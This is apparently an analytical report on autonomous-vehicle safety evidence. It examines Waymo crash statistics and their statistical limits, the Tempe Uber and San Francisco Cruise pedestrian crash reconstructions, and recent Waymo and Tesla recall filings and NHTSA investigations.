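The human benchmark includes drunk and drowsy drivers and old cars without modern safety equipment, so beating it is a lower standard than beating an attentive driver in a new car. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the whole driving population, and 86% and 90% fewer than the newest cars fitted with driver aids. The age of the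 cars therefore explains little of the difference, but the study did not isolate sober, attentive drivers.

Critics also point out that Waymo drives on urban roads it has mapped in advance. Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's crashes with human crashes in the same places and on the same types of road. This answers the criticism well for those roads but gives no estimate for others. The results also vary among the cities where Waymo operates. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the crash rate 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% above, though the sample was small. A company that expands from Phoenix to a city more like San Francisco shouldn't expect the same advantage.

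Empty cars lower the injury rate of robotaxi crashes, because a robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that about half of the driverless crashes in all operators' federal crash reports involved an empty vehicle. In one set of 167 driverless crashes, 28% caused an injury, compared with 66% of human crashes. Counting only occupied robotaxis, the share rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent gap. They affect the comparison of pedestrian injuries much less, because a car can hurt a pedestrian whether or not it has passengers.

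Software changes are harder to account for. A cumulative total combines every version Waymo has used, including versions it later replaced, some through recalls. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles in four cities by the end of 2025 and about 215 million in the same four by the end of March 2026, so the latest quarter supplied about a fifth of the miles. If an update had doubled the rate of some kind of crash on 1 January 2026, the cumulative rate for that crash would have risen by only about 20%. The pedestrian figure was stable, at 92% after 56.7 million miles and 93% after 220 million, which is some reassurance. But the later total includes the earlier miles, so it isn't a separate test of the newer software.

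### What a crash report leaves out

Track tests and crash rates don't identify the step at which a hazard was missed. When a Waymo car struck a child in January 2026, the collision counted as one crash regardless of how early the car had detected the child. If a car fails to detect a child on the pavement but happens to drive past safely, the failure doesn't appear in the crash rate.

The written parts of the federal reports are less useful than they could be because the operators write them. Jang used a language model to identify the striking vehicle from each report. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle struck the other, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7. Jang attributes the difference to how the operators framed events. The texts also omit some injuries. In 7.5% of the injury crashes that Jang checked, the model classified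 the crash as too minor to report to the police because the text didn't mention the injury.

### Zero events and rare hazards

A fleet may have no crashes of a particular kind because its cars handle the hazard well, or because they have rarely met it. The *rule of three* gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record. Suppose a crash happens at an average rate of λ per mile, independently each time. The probability of none in *n* miles is

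P(0) = e^(−λn)

The upper 95% limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and so

λ ≈ 3 / n

Zero events in 100 million miles are therefore compatible with a rate as high as 3 per 100 million, or one per 33 million miles. For zero events in 220 million miles, the upper limit is one per 73 million miles. If an update has changed how the cars respond, so that only the roughly 45 million miles of the latest quarter are relevant, the upper limit is one per 15 million miles.

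Even when a fleet has had crashes, its overall crash rate can conceal a hazard that its cars often miss. Suppose a fleet meets a ladder lying flat in the lane once in ten million miles, and misses it half the time. In 100 million miles it meets ten ladders and misses five. At the rates the IIHS study found, Waymo would have about 128 police-reportable crashes over that distance, and human drivers about 400. Even if all five misses led to additional reportable crashes, Waymo's count would rise only to 133 and its advantage would fall from 68% to 67%, too small a change to show that the cars miss half the ladders.

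Whether the flaw would show up in the crash record depends on how much harm it does. Over 220 million miles, the same fleet would miss about 11 ladders. If every miss caused a serious injury, ladders alone would cause about 11 such crashes, whereas Waymo's figures imply about 3 from all causes. The chance of getting 3 or fewer when 11 are expected is about 0.5%, so the record is good evidence against a flaw that frequent and that harmful. If only one miss in ten caused a serious injury, ladders would cause about one such crash, which could easily be among the three.

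Small numbers of runs also limit what track tests can show. The Subaru made 53 runs across 26 combinations of direction, clothing and lighting. That is about two runs per combination, or four for each outfit at each lighting level when both directions are counted. A car that fails 53% of the time would still complete four runs without a failure one time in twenty. The Subaru's perfect results for particular outfits and lighting levels are therefore weaker evidence than they look, although its record across all 53 runs is strong.

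To show with 95% confidence that a car misses a particular hazard less than 5% of the time, testers need 59 runs without a miss. They could stage that many on a track in a few days. A fleet that encounters the hazard once every ten million miles would have to drive about 590 million miles to encounter it 59 times.

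## Crash investigations in Tempe, 2018, and San Francisco, 2023

Investigators can learn from a crashed car's logs, but not from a crash rate, what the car's system detected, how it classified the object and what it did next. They have done so in unusual detail for two crashes of automated vehicles in the United States. In both, the car hit a pedestrian whom its sensors had first detected several seconds earlier.

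The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the Tempe crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Cruise (2024), the company that ran the car in the San Francisco crash, released the fullest account of that crash, a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel with a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

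### Tempe: registered at 108 metres

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV was driving north through Tempe, Arizona, in the right-hand lane. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted it with an automated driving system that was still under development, so an Uber employee sat at the wheel to supervise. A woman pushing a bicycle was crossing the road from the left, at a place with street lighting but no crosswalk. The SUV hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

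The system first registered her 5.6 seconds before impact. At 43 mph, or 19.2 metres per second, the SUV had this much road left:

19.2 × 5.6 ≈ 108 m

Uber let the system brake at up to 7 m/s². At that rate the SUV would have needed

v² / 2a = 19.2² / (2 × 7) ≈ 26 m

to stop, about a quarter of the distance available. The table follows the labels and predicted paths in the log. Its distances assume a steady 43 mph.

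| Seconds before impact | Distance | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 108 m | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 100 m | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 81 m | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 75 m | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 73 to 52 m | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | 50 m | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 48 m | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
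| 1.5 | 29 m | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | 23 m | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The system predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on its label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the system treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the object's past positions, so it kept losing the evidence that the pedestrian was moving steadily towards the SUV's lane.

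The system also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still use such a person's observed movement to predict a crossing, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one.

The NTSB writes that the system failed to classify her as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk and the design did not account for jaywalking. But the same report also states that the system could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks and only failed to assign them a goal. The NTSB's explanation therefore accounts better for the system's failure to predict her path than for its failure to label her a pedestrian. It remains unclear why the lidar data led to the labels "vehicle" and "bicycle". The outline of a person beside a bicycle may not have fitted any of the classes well.

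Lost tracking history was only part of the problem. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed at "bicycle" and tracking was unbroken. The system still predicted that the bicycle would continue in the next lane, apparently because the goal it assigned to bicycles outweighed the sideways movement. A stable label would have helped only if the goal assigned with it had allowed for crossing the road.

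### A second without braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system treated her as a stationary object partly in its lane and planned to pass on the right, the side she was walking towards. Three tenths of a second later, that plan no longer worked, and the system registered an emergency.

Uber defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and waited for the operator to take over. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. If a collision was still avoidable after the delay, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. In Tempe, the delay ended 0.2 seconds before the collision.

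Uber told investigators that it introduced the delay because false alarms could have made the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. Autoware's radar documentation describes the same problem with phantom obstacles. Uber addressed it by making a person responsible for emergency braking.

The system's one-second suppression of braking probably did less damage than the four seconds before it. With 1.2 seconds left, the SUV was about 23 metres away and needed 26 to stop, even if it braked instantly at 7 m/s². Such braking would have cut the impact speed to about 15 mph, which might well have saved her life. But the system also limited how fast braking could build up, and at 5 m/s³ it would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full force. With that limit, the SUV needed about 39 metres to stop, and braking from 23 metres away would have cut the impact speed only to about 34 mph. To stop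 in time within its own limits, the system had to start braking about two seconds before impact, when it had labelled her a bicycle and predicted that she would stay in the next lane.

### The factory brakes and the operator

The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which included pedestrian detection, switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo gave two technical reasons: the Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between competing commands.

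Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with its own system active. The SUV missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It could miss her without stopping, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The SUV's speed was also at the 43 mph limit of the pedestrian function. A track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, is better evidence. In that test, a car of the same model travelling at the same speed either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed a great deal before hitting it.

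The operator, who was the last safeguard, had a television programme streaming on her phone throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking at the bottom of the centre console. She looked down again about six seconds before impact, looked up with one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the collision. Because she was looking away from the road, this was not one of the "looked but failed to see" errors that Wolfe and colleagues describe. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond.

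The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people in each car to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed recordings from the camera facing the driver's seat. The NTSB also cited the pedestrian's crossing, which drugs may have affected, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. It considered the software's limitations normal for a system under development and thought Uber should have covered them with other safeguards. That is a reasonable way to assign responsibility for a test programme, but in a car with no operator to take over, the same software failure would be the main cause.

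### San Francisco: struck in the next lane

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver pulled away side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which struck her 2.9 seconds later.

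By then, the Cruise car had tracked her under the correct label for more than half a minute. It also labelled and tracked the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for the two were consistent with a collision. But Exponent found that the planner checked only whether either of them would enter the Cruise car's path, and did not account for the possibility that they would hit each other. In the seconds after the Nissan struck her, the Cruise car sped up from 17.6 to 19.1 mph.

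The system's tracking of the pedestrian became intermittent within a second of the first impact, as she was carried along and thrown. It last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the second impact. The car then began to brake and steer away because it had detected something in the space ahead, and it hit her at 18.6 mph. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which notified the regulator of the defect, states that the car "braked aggressively", but the braking had reduced its speed by half a mile per hour before the impact.

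Exponent calculated that the car would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact to avoid the woman. She landed in its lane at just that moment. A human driver surprised at night typically needs two to three seconds to react and, at the car's speed, another second or so to stop. Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too, and that the car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision.

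The conclusion about human drivers is well supported, but the one about the car is hard to reconcile with Exponent's figures. If the car had to start braking by 0.78 seconds before impact, it had 2.1 seconds after the first collision to do so, which is far longer than a computer needs. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also argues that the car had several ways to avoid the initial impact, and that its programming kept it from recognising that a pedestrian in the adjacent lane was about to be hit. Some doubt remains because Cruise blacked out many of the technical passages before publication, so readers of the public version cannot check the full calculation.

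### Why the car moved off again

After the impact the car braked to a halt in 1.78 seconds. It stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on with the woman underneath, reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise had programmed two main responses to a collision. The car would either stop and stay where it was or pull over to the outermost lane to get out of traffic. The choice depended partly on where the impact had been, which the collision software calculated from the object tracks of the last moments before contact. By then the pedestrian was lying on the road, and the lidar sensors that fed those tracks could detect only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The resulting track placed her beside the car, so the software registered a side collision, which Cruise classed as less severe, and ordered the car to pull over.

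The wrong position mattered at this step, not the label, because the software responded to every object other than a vehicle as it would to a pedestrian. A second error then led the car to move. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the system didn't accept the spot as a place to stop.

The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to the car's wide-angle left camera from impact until the car's final stop. The system briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. The car stopped only because its left rear wheel was turning differently from the others. After 5.8 seconds, the car's self-monitoring treated the mismatch as a fault and triggered an immediate stop. Exponent notes that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

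The recall filing covers the same event in a few paragraphs, attributing the dragging to the response the collision software selected. It mentions neither the map error nor the legs visible in the camera image. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the regulator's standard form, lists the cause of the defect as "NR", for not reported. The filings describe the car's error but do not explain how it lost track of the person under it.

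Cruise's account of the crash and its response should be read with some caution. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Exponent worked from data that Cruise supplied and could not guarantee that the data were complete. The report is still critical of Cruise. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met its regulators the next day. In those meetings, Cruise's staff played, or tried to play, a video of the dragging over connections that sometimes failed, but did not mention the dragging themselves. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later.

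### Which failures came from the task

The table sorts the failures of the two systems by the four ways of losing a hazard.

| Failure | Nearest category | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe: changing labels | Misclassification | Perception and tracking software |
| Tempe: no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | None | Task scope |
| Tempe: no alert when the emergency began | Reporting omission | Task scope |
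| Tempe: braking held back for a second | Wrong priority | Uber's policy on false alarms |
| San Francisco: no allowance for a collision between others | None | Task scope |
| San Francisco: person lost in front of and under the car | Missed detection | Blocked lidar view, and partly task scope |
| San Francisco: moving off after the impact | Missed detection | Map error and Cruise's policy on pulling over |

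Both systems had labels for the objects involved in the crashes. Uber's had classes for pedestrians and bicycles, and Cruise's labelled the woman correctly until the Nissan hit her. A longer label set would have made no difference in San Francisco, but a class for people pushing bicycles might have helped in Tempe.

Task scope had its clearest effects after detection, when the systems predicted what would happen next, and these effects don't fit well into the four categories. Cruise's system had detected, labelled and located the objects correctly. But its planner checked only whether anything would enter the car's path, so it didn't account for a collision in the next lane until the impact threw a person into the car's lane. Uber's engineers had similarly left crossing outside a crosswalk off the list of goals their system could assign to a pedestrian. They can't have thought such crossings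 were rare, since Uber's training course had operators practise for jaywalkers.

The missing alert in Tempe is the closest parallel in either crash to the omissions that Shin measured. The system had determined that a collision was imminent, but nobody had given it the task of alerting the operator immediately. An earlier alert would probably not have saved the woman, because the operator looked up about a second before impact anyway, and that was too late.

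The failure involving the legs in the camera image is harder to categorize. Missed detection fits better than a reporting omission because, although the system briefly registered the legs, no part of it identified them as belonging to a person. Task scope also played some part, because the software that judged the collision relied on lidar tracks while a camera had the better view.

After the car lost track of the pedestrian, it pulled over, which was the planned response to what its software had registered. Whether that plan was wise is a question of company practice. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* argues that Cruise could have prevented the dragging by making the car wait for confirmation from remote staff before it moved again, or by keeping a safety driver on board. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) adds that the contractors who assisted the cars remotely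 seem to have known of the dragging almost at once, while Cruise's crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning.

### What the companies changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the Tempe crash and resumed nine months later with new software. The software now kept an object's past positions when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable impact, and raised the limit on jerk (how quickly braking can increase) from 5 to 20 m/s³. A change of radar frequency allowed the Volvo's own emergency braking to stay on.

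Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018. The system classified the woman correctly at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and braked in time. Uber was testing its own fix on a crash it already knew about, so the result shows that the fix works in that case but is only weak evidence of how the software would handle other people crossing the road.

Uber went back to two people per car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. In late 2019 it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 mph. It had found no rise in false alarms at these speeds since removing the delay, but it had not tested the same settings at 45 mph, where it had originally introduced the delay.

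Cruise recalled the collision software in all 950 of its driverless cars in November 2023. According to the filing, a car with the update would have stayed where it was after the October impact. The update changed only how the car behaved after a collision, and the filing describes no change to the planner, which had not responded to the danger in the next lane.

Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Cruise's chief executive resigned, and that the company dismissed nine executives and lost 24% of its staff. Cruise also created the post of chief safety officer. But by the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had ceased business and had no automated cars on public roads, according to the agency's *ODI Resume* (2025).

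### Why two crashes don't give a rate

These reconstructions show how the failures unfolded to within fractions of a second, but not how often such failures occur. By the time of the crash, Uber's fleet had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles, and its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Most of those encounters must have ended safely. To estimate the risk, one would need to know how often the system kept changing its label for the person, and how often the person was far enough away for this not to matter.

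Uber's earlier crash record gave little warning. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, and in two a passer-by vandalised it. A test car hit something only twice, and never a pedestrian. In one case an operator had swerved to avoid an oncoming car. In the other the system drove into a bent bollard that was leaning into its lane, which in hindsight looks like a hint of trouble with unusual obstacles.

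NHTSA analysed 2,759 reports that Cruise had identified, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of these were collisions, three of them with injuries, and in all five the car had taken evasive action. Quinn Emanuel's report, citing Cruise, describes the October crash as the first pedestrian injury in over five million miles, which is hard to reconcile with the three injury collisions in NHTSA's analysis. NHTSA does not date the incidents, so some may have happened later or outside the mileage that Cruise was counting. The figures do not measure how often the failure that led to the dragging occurs.

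Once Cruise's engineers knew how the collision software had failed, they spent about three weeks searching past driving data and running simulations for situations in which it would make the same mistake. According to the recall report, Cruise estimated that the flaw would cause one collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. The crash itself hardly narrows that range, because one event in five million miles is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from one per 0.9 million miles to one per 200 million. On Cruise's estimate, a fleet with this flaw would have between 2 and 22 such collisions in 220 million miles, the distance Waymo's fleet had driven by March 2026.

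## Recall filings and defect investigations, 2024 to 2026

Investigators have reconstructed few automated-vehicle failures in as much detail as the Tempe and San Francisco crashes. For most others, the public has only recall reports written by companies and investigation summaries written by NHTSA. These documents are a few pages long and rarely include log data, but they cover faults that a whole fleet shares, including some that have not hurt anyone.

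### How far to trust the documents

A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles or equipment must file a Part 573 report with NHTSA. The report must include the number of products involved, the defect, its risk and cause, the events that led to the decision, and the remedy. Waymo owns all its recalled cars and updates their software itself, so none go back to a dealer. It lists the defect as present in 100% of them because they all had the same software fault, but most may never have made the mistake on the road.

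The company has the logs, so nobody is better placed to explain the cause, but it also chooses how much to disclose. Waymo left the cause field blank in its reports on school buses, flooded roads and freeway work zones, much as Cruise had entered "NR" in 2023. Waymo put its explanations elsewhere in the form, usually in a few sentences. NHTSA checks the reports for gaps. In its reply to the flood report, it required an amendment because Waymo had not described a remedy. But such a reply doesn't mean that the agency's engineers have tested the company's explanation.

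NHTSA's own investigations usually begin with a preliminary evaluation, which the agency can close or upgrade to a more thorough engineering analysis. If it doubts that an earlier recall solved the problem, it can open a recall query. The summary it publishes at the start of an investigation lists suspicions and questions, sometimes based on a single event. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) was based on one incident that NHTSA had learned of from the media. The agency thought others had very likely occurred, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. A closing summary is better evidence because investigators have questioned the company by then, though they still depend heavily on its data.

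### Past the ramp-closure signs

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway work zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo recalled the driving systems of all 3,871 cars that could use freeways without a driver. It filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with NHTSA on 17 June, and NHTSA published an amended version dated 2 July.

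Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the work zone "and/or" were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". For Phoenix, it says only that the cars did not recognise the signs. The cameras may have missed them, or the software may have detected a sign without identifying it as a closure. For the Bay Area, Waymo lists both causes but does not say which applied to each of the seven events or what the other hazards were.

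Waymo mentions no collisions with the cones, so a car that drove between them probably detected them as objects to avoid. It failed to recognize that a row of cones closes the lane behind it. Gangisetty and colleagues found a similar weakness in small vision-language models, which identified road users at junctions more reliably than they judged hazards.

The two causes can also be hard to separate even with full access to the logs. Planners commonly compare possible paths by adding up penalties. Waymo does not publish its method, but a simplified planner with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Let *p* be the probability that the software assigns to a lane being closed, *W* the penalty for entering a closed lane, and *H* the penalty for staying near some other hazard. The car enters the lane if

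p × W < H

With W = 100 and H = 30, a car that estimates a 20% probability of a closure enters the lane, because 0.2 × 100 = 20, which is less than 30. At 40% it stays out. Engineers could call the error at 20% a failure of recognition, because the estimate is far too low for a lane full of road workers, or a wrong priority, because even a one-in-five chance of hitting a road worker should keep a car out. Raising W to 200 would correct the error, but the car would then also avoid open lanes that merely resemble a work zone and stay near the other hazard instead.

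According to the amended report, Waymo's new software recognises freeway work zones better and gives them more weight against other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that it may be in a work zone, which should reduce the danger if the other two changes fail. Outside the software, Waymo introduced measures to identify planned work zones in advance and to let remote staff do more for a car that has entered one. Advance information can make up for a sign that the car can't read, but only if the closure was scheduled.

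In the June version, Waymo gave none of this detail and promised software improvements, "additional operational protocols" and better performance around work zones. It began updating cars on 16 June, let them back onto freeways from 25 June and finished the update by 29 June.

After the Phoenix events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures that included "improved awareness and response to freeway closures". This repair proved incomplete when the Bay Area events occurred, four weeks after Waymo's safety committee first met about Phoenix. In the Bay Area, the cars encountered cones between lanes instead of signs at a ramp, so the first repair may have covered only one form of closure.

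The 13 events happened on only three days, so they probably don't represent 13 different situations that the software couldn't handle. Human drivers at a confusing closure will make different mistakes or none, but cars with identical software are likely to repeat the same mistake, so the count depends partly on how many of them come past. There may also have been more than 13 events, since Waymo mentions having considered "other events". Nobody outside the company can calculate how often its cars failed without knowing how many work zones they passed safely.

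### Why cars that had stopped for a school bus moved off again

A stopped school bus in the United States flashes red lights and extends a stop arm from its side while children get on or off. Under Texas law, drivers who approach it must stop and stay stopped. On 22 September 2025, in the Atlanta incident that led to NHTSA's investigation, a Waymo car came out of a side street and stopped at the right-hand side of a bus. It then drove around the front of the bus, near the children getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm.

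Waymo explained the behaviour in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 driving systems. Its cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. While a car waited for a school bus, the new predictions sometimes caused the system to classify the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car then moved off to clear the path.

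This is the clearest example of wrong priority in any of the filings. The system responded correctly by slowing or stopping, but a goal that makes sense around a city bus at a bus stop then overrode that response. Better cameras or more labels would not have prevented this. The system may even have moved off because it correctly identified the bus as a priority vehicle.

Waymo writes that the feature existed before the change to prediction but caused this behaviour only afterwards. Engineers who tested the new prediction method on its own might therefore have found nothing wrong.

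The repair made the cars prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over not impeding other vehicles. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November 2025. The company knew of 12 traffic citations that it attributed to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November. It knew of no collisions, so the violations don't count against its low crash rate. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

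Waymo's safety chief described the recall to CBS News as voluntary. NHTSA had not ordered it but had applied pressure. On 24 November, an agency official wrote to Waymo about the violations in Austin and asked whether it had fixed the software (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo's safety board decided on the recall eight days later. The next day, NHTSA formally demanded information from Waymo (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

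### Violations after the update

In a letter to Waymo, the Austin school district reported its own count of 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the violations came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to the district that updates were in place. These five are weak evidence that the repair failed, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November.

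Later violations are harder to explain that way. The district had counted 24 violations in total by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Five of those came in the eight weeks after the letter of 20 November, or about 0.6 a week. The rate appeared to fall by more than half, but schools were closed for part of that time, so the real improvement was smaller.

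The NTSB opened its own inquiry, HWY26FH007, and described one of the later incidents in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on the other side of the road. The car then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

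The car responded correctly at first and was right to ask for help. The human agent then gave it a wrong answer, and the NTSB had not determined why when it published this preliminary account in March. Waymo's update changed the priority between two goals, which can't correct a wrong answer from a person. If many of the later incidents happened this way, the update may have worked as Waymo described and still not have stopped cars from passing buses.

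Five human drivers passed the same bus during the same stop, four of them before the Waymo car moved. Their behaviour makes Waymo's comparison with human drivers plausible, but a crossing child's safety depends on every driver stopping, so doing better than drivers who often ignore the rule is a low standard.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation and opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency is examining whether the repair was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing, reports that NHTSA marked the incident total as confidential.

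"Most" sounds worse than it may be. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo completed the update, and about 50 weeks passed between then and the opening of the query. If cars had passed buses at the same weekly rate throughout, about 85% of the incidents would have come after the update:

50 / (50 + 9) ≈ 85%

If only slightly more than half did, the weekly rate fell by about 80%. School holidays make the real drop smaller than this, while the growth in Waymo's driving makes the drop per mile larger. NHTSA has not published the dates needed to work out the size of the drop, but it did find that cars kept passing buses after the repair.

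Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received "no citations since March". According to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, the company also promised to answer the agency's questions. It favours further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that companies can keep updating.

The absence of citations since March is encouraging, but citations are an incomplete count because someone has to record each violation and decide to issue a ticket. In the event Waymo lists as the first known case of the fault, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on, and no citation followed. The period since March also includes the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run.

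### Floodwater, a hidden child and fixed barriers

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. The company recalled 3,791 driving systems after this one event.

The closest category is wrong priority, because the system detected the hazard but gave it too little weight. Waymo says the defect is limited to faster roads, where stopping in the lane is also dangerous, so the planner may have weighed the two risks against each other. But the company doesn't explain why the car didn't stop. The software may instead have estimated that the water was shallow enough to cross, which would be closer to a misclassification.

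Waymo first narrowed the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. These limits can protect passengers immediately without changing the driving software, but a car that meets unexpected water may still respond as before. Waymo was still developing the final remedy as of the May report.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. No sensor could have detected the hazard earlier. Waymo told the agency about the crash that day and reported that the child's injuries were minor. The NTSB, which is also investigating, says that the child did not need to be taken to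 hospital and that one of Waymo's remote agents called the emergency services.

NHTSA is asking whether the car was cautious enough, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. Speed matters more than detection in such a case. At the 7 m/s² braking rate used in the Tempe calculations, a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 3 metres from 15 mph. If a child appears 5 metres ahead, only the slower car can stop in time, even if both detect the child immediately.

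A system can recognise every visible object correctly and still drive too fast. The combination of a school, a crossing guard and a row of double-parked cars is a clue to slow down, but a list of labelled boxes doesn't capture that combination. NHTSA has not established whether this happened in Santa Monica.

Waymo recalled 1,212 cars in May 2025 because some had hit fixed barriers, according to *Waymos Recalled Over Risk They’ll Drive at Speed Into Freeway Construction Zones*. NHTSA's investigation had cited at least seven incidents between December 2022 and April 2024. The collision count doesn't show whether the cars failed to detect the barriers or detected them and misjudged the gap.

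None of these filings concerns debris lying in the road. The lack of filings is poor evidence that the cars handle debris well, because a defect investigation usually starts when somebody notices a pattern. The Austin school bus that the NTSB described had several external cameras, including some that record drivers who pass its stop arms, and the school district collected the violations. Nobody keeps a similar count of cars that drive over debris, and a car that drives over a ladder on an empty road at night may leave no record outside the company's logs.

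### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's largest recent investigation of missed objects concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver assistance system in an estimated 2.4 million cars. The agency opened it in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. By March 2026, when it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) presents the findings.

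Tesla began removing radar from its system in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras alone. It added software that is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded the cameras' view and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software did not detect common conditions that impaired visibility, or it gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of those, the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

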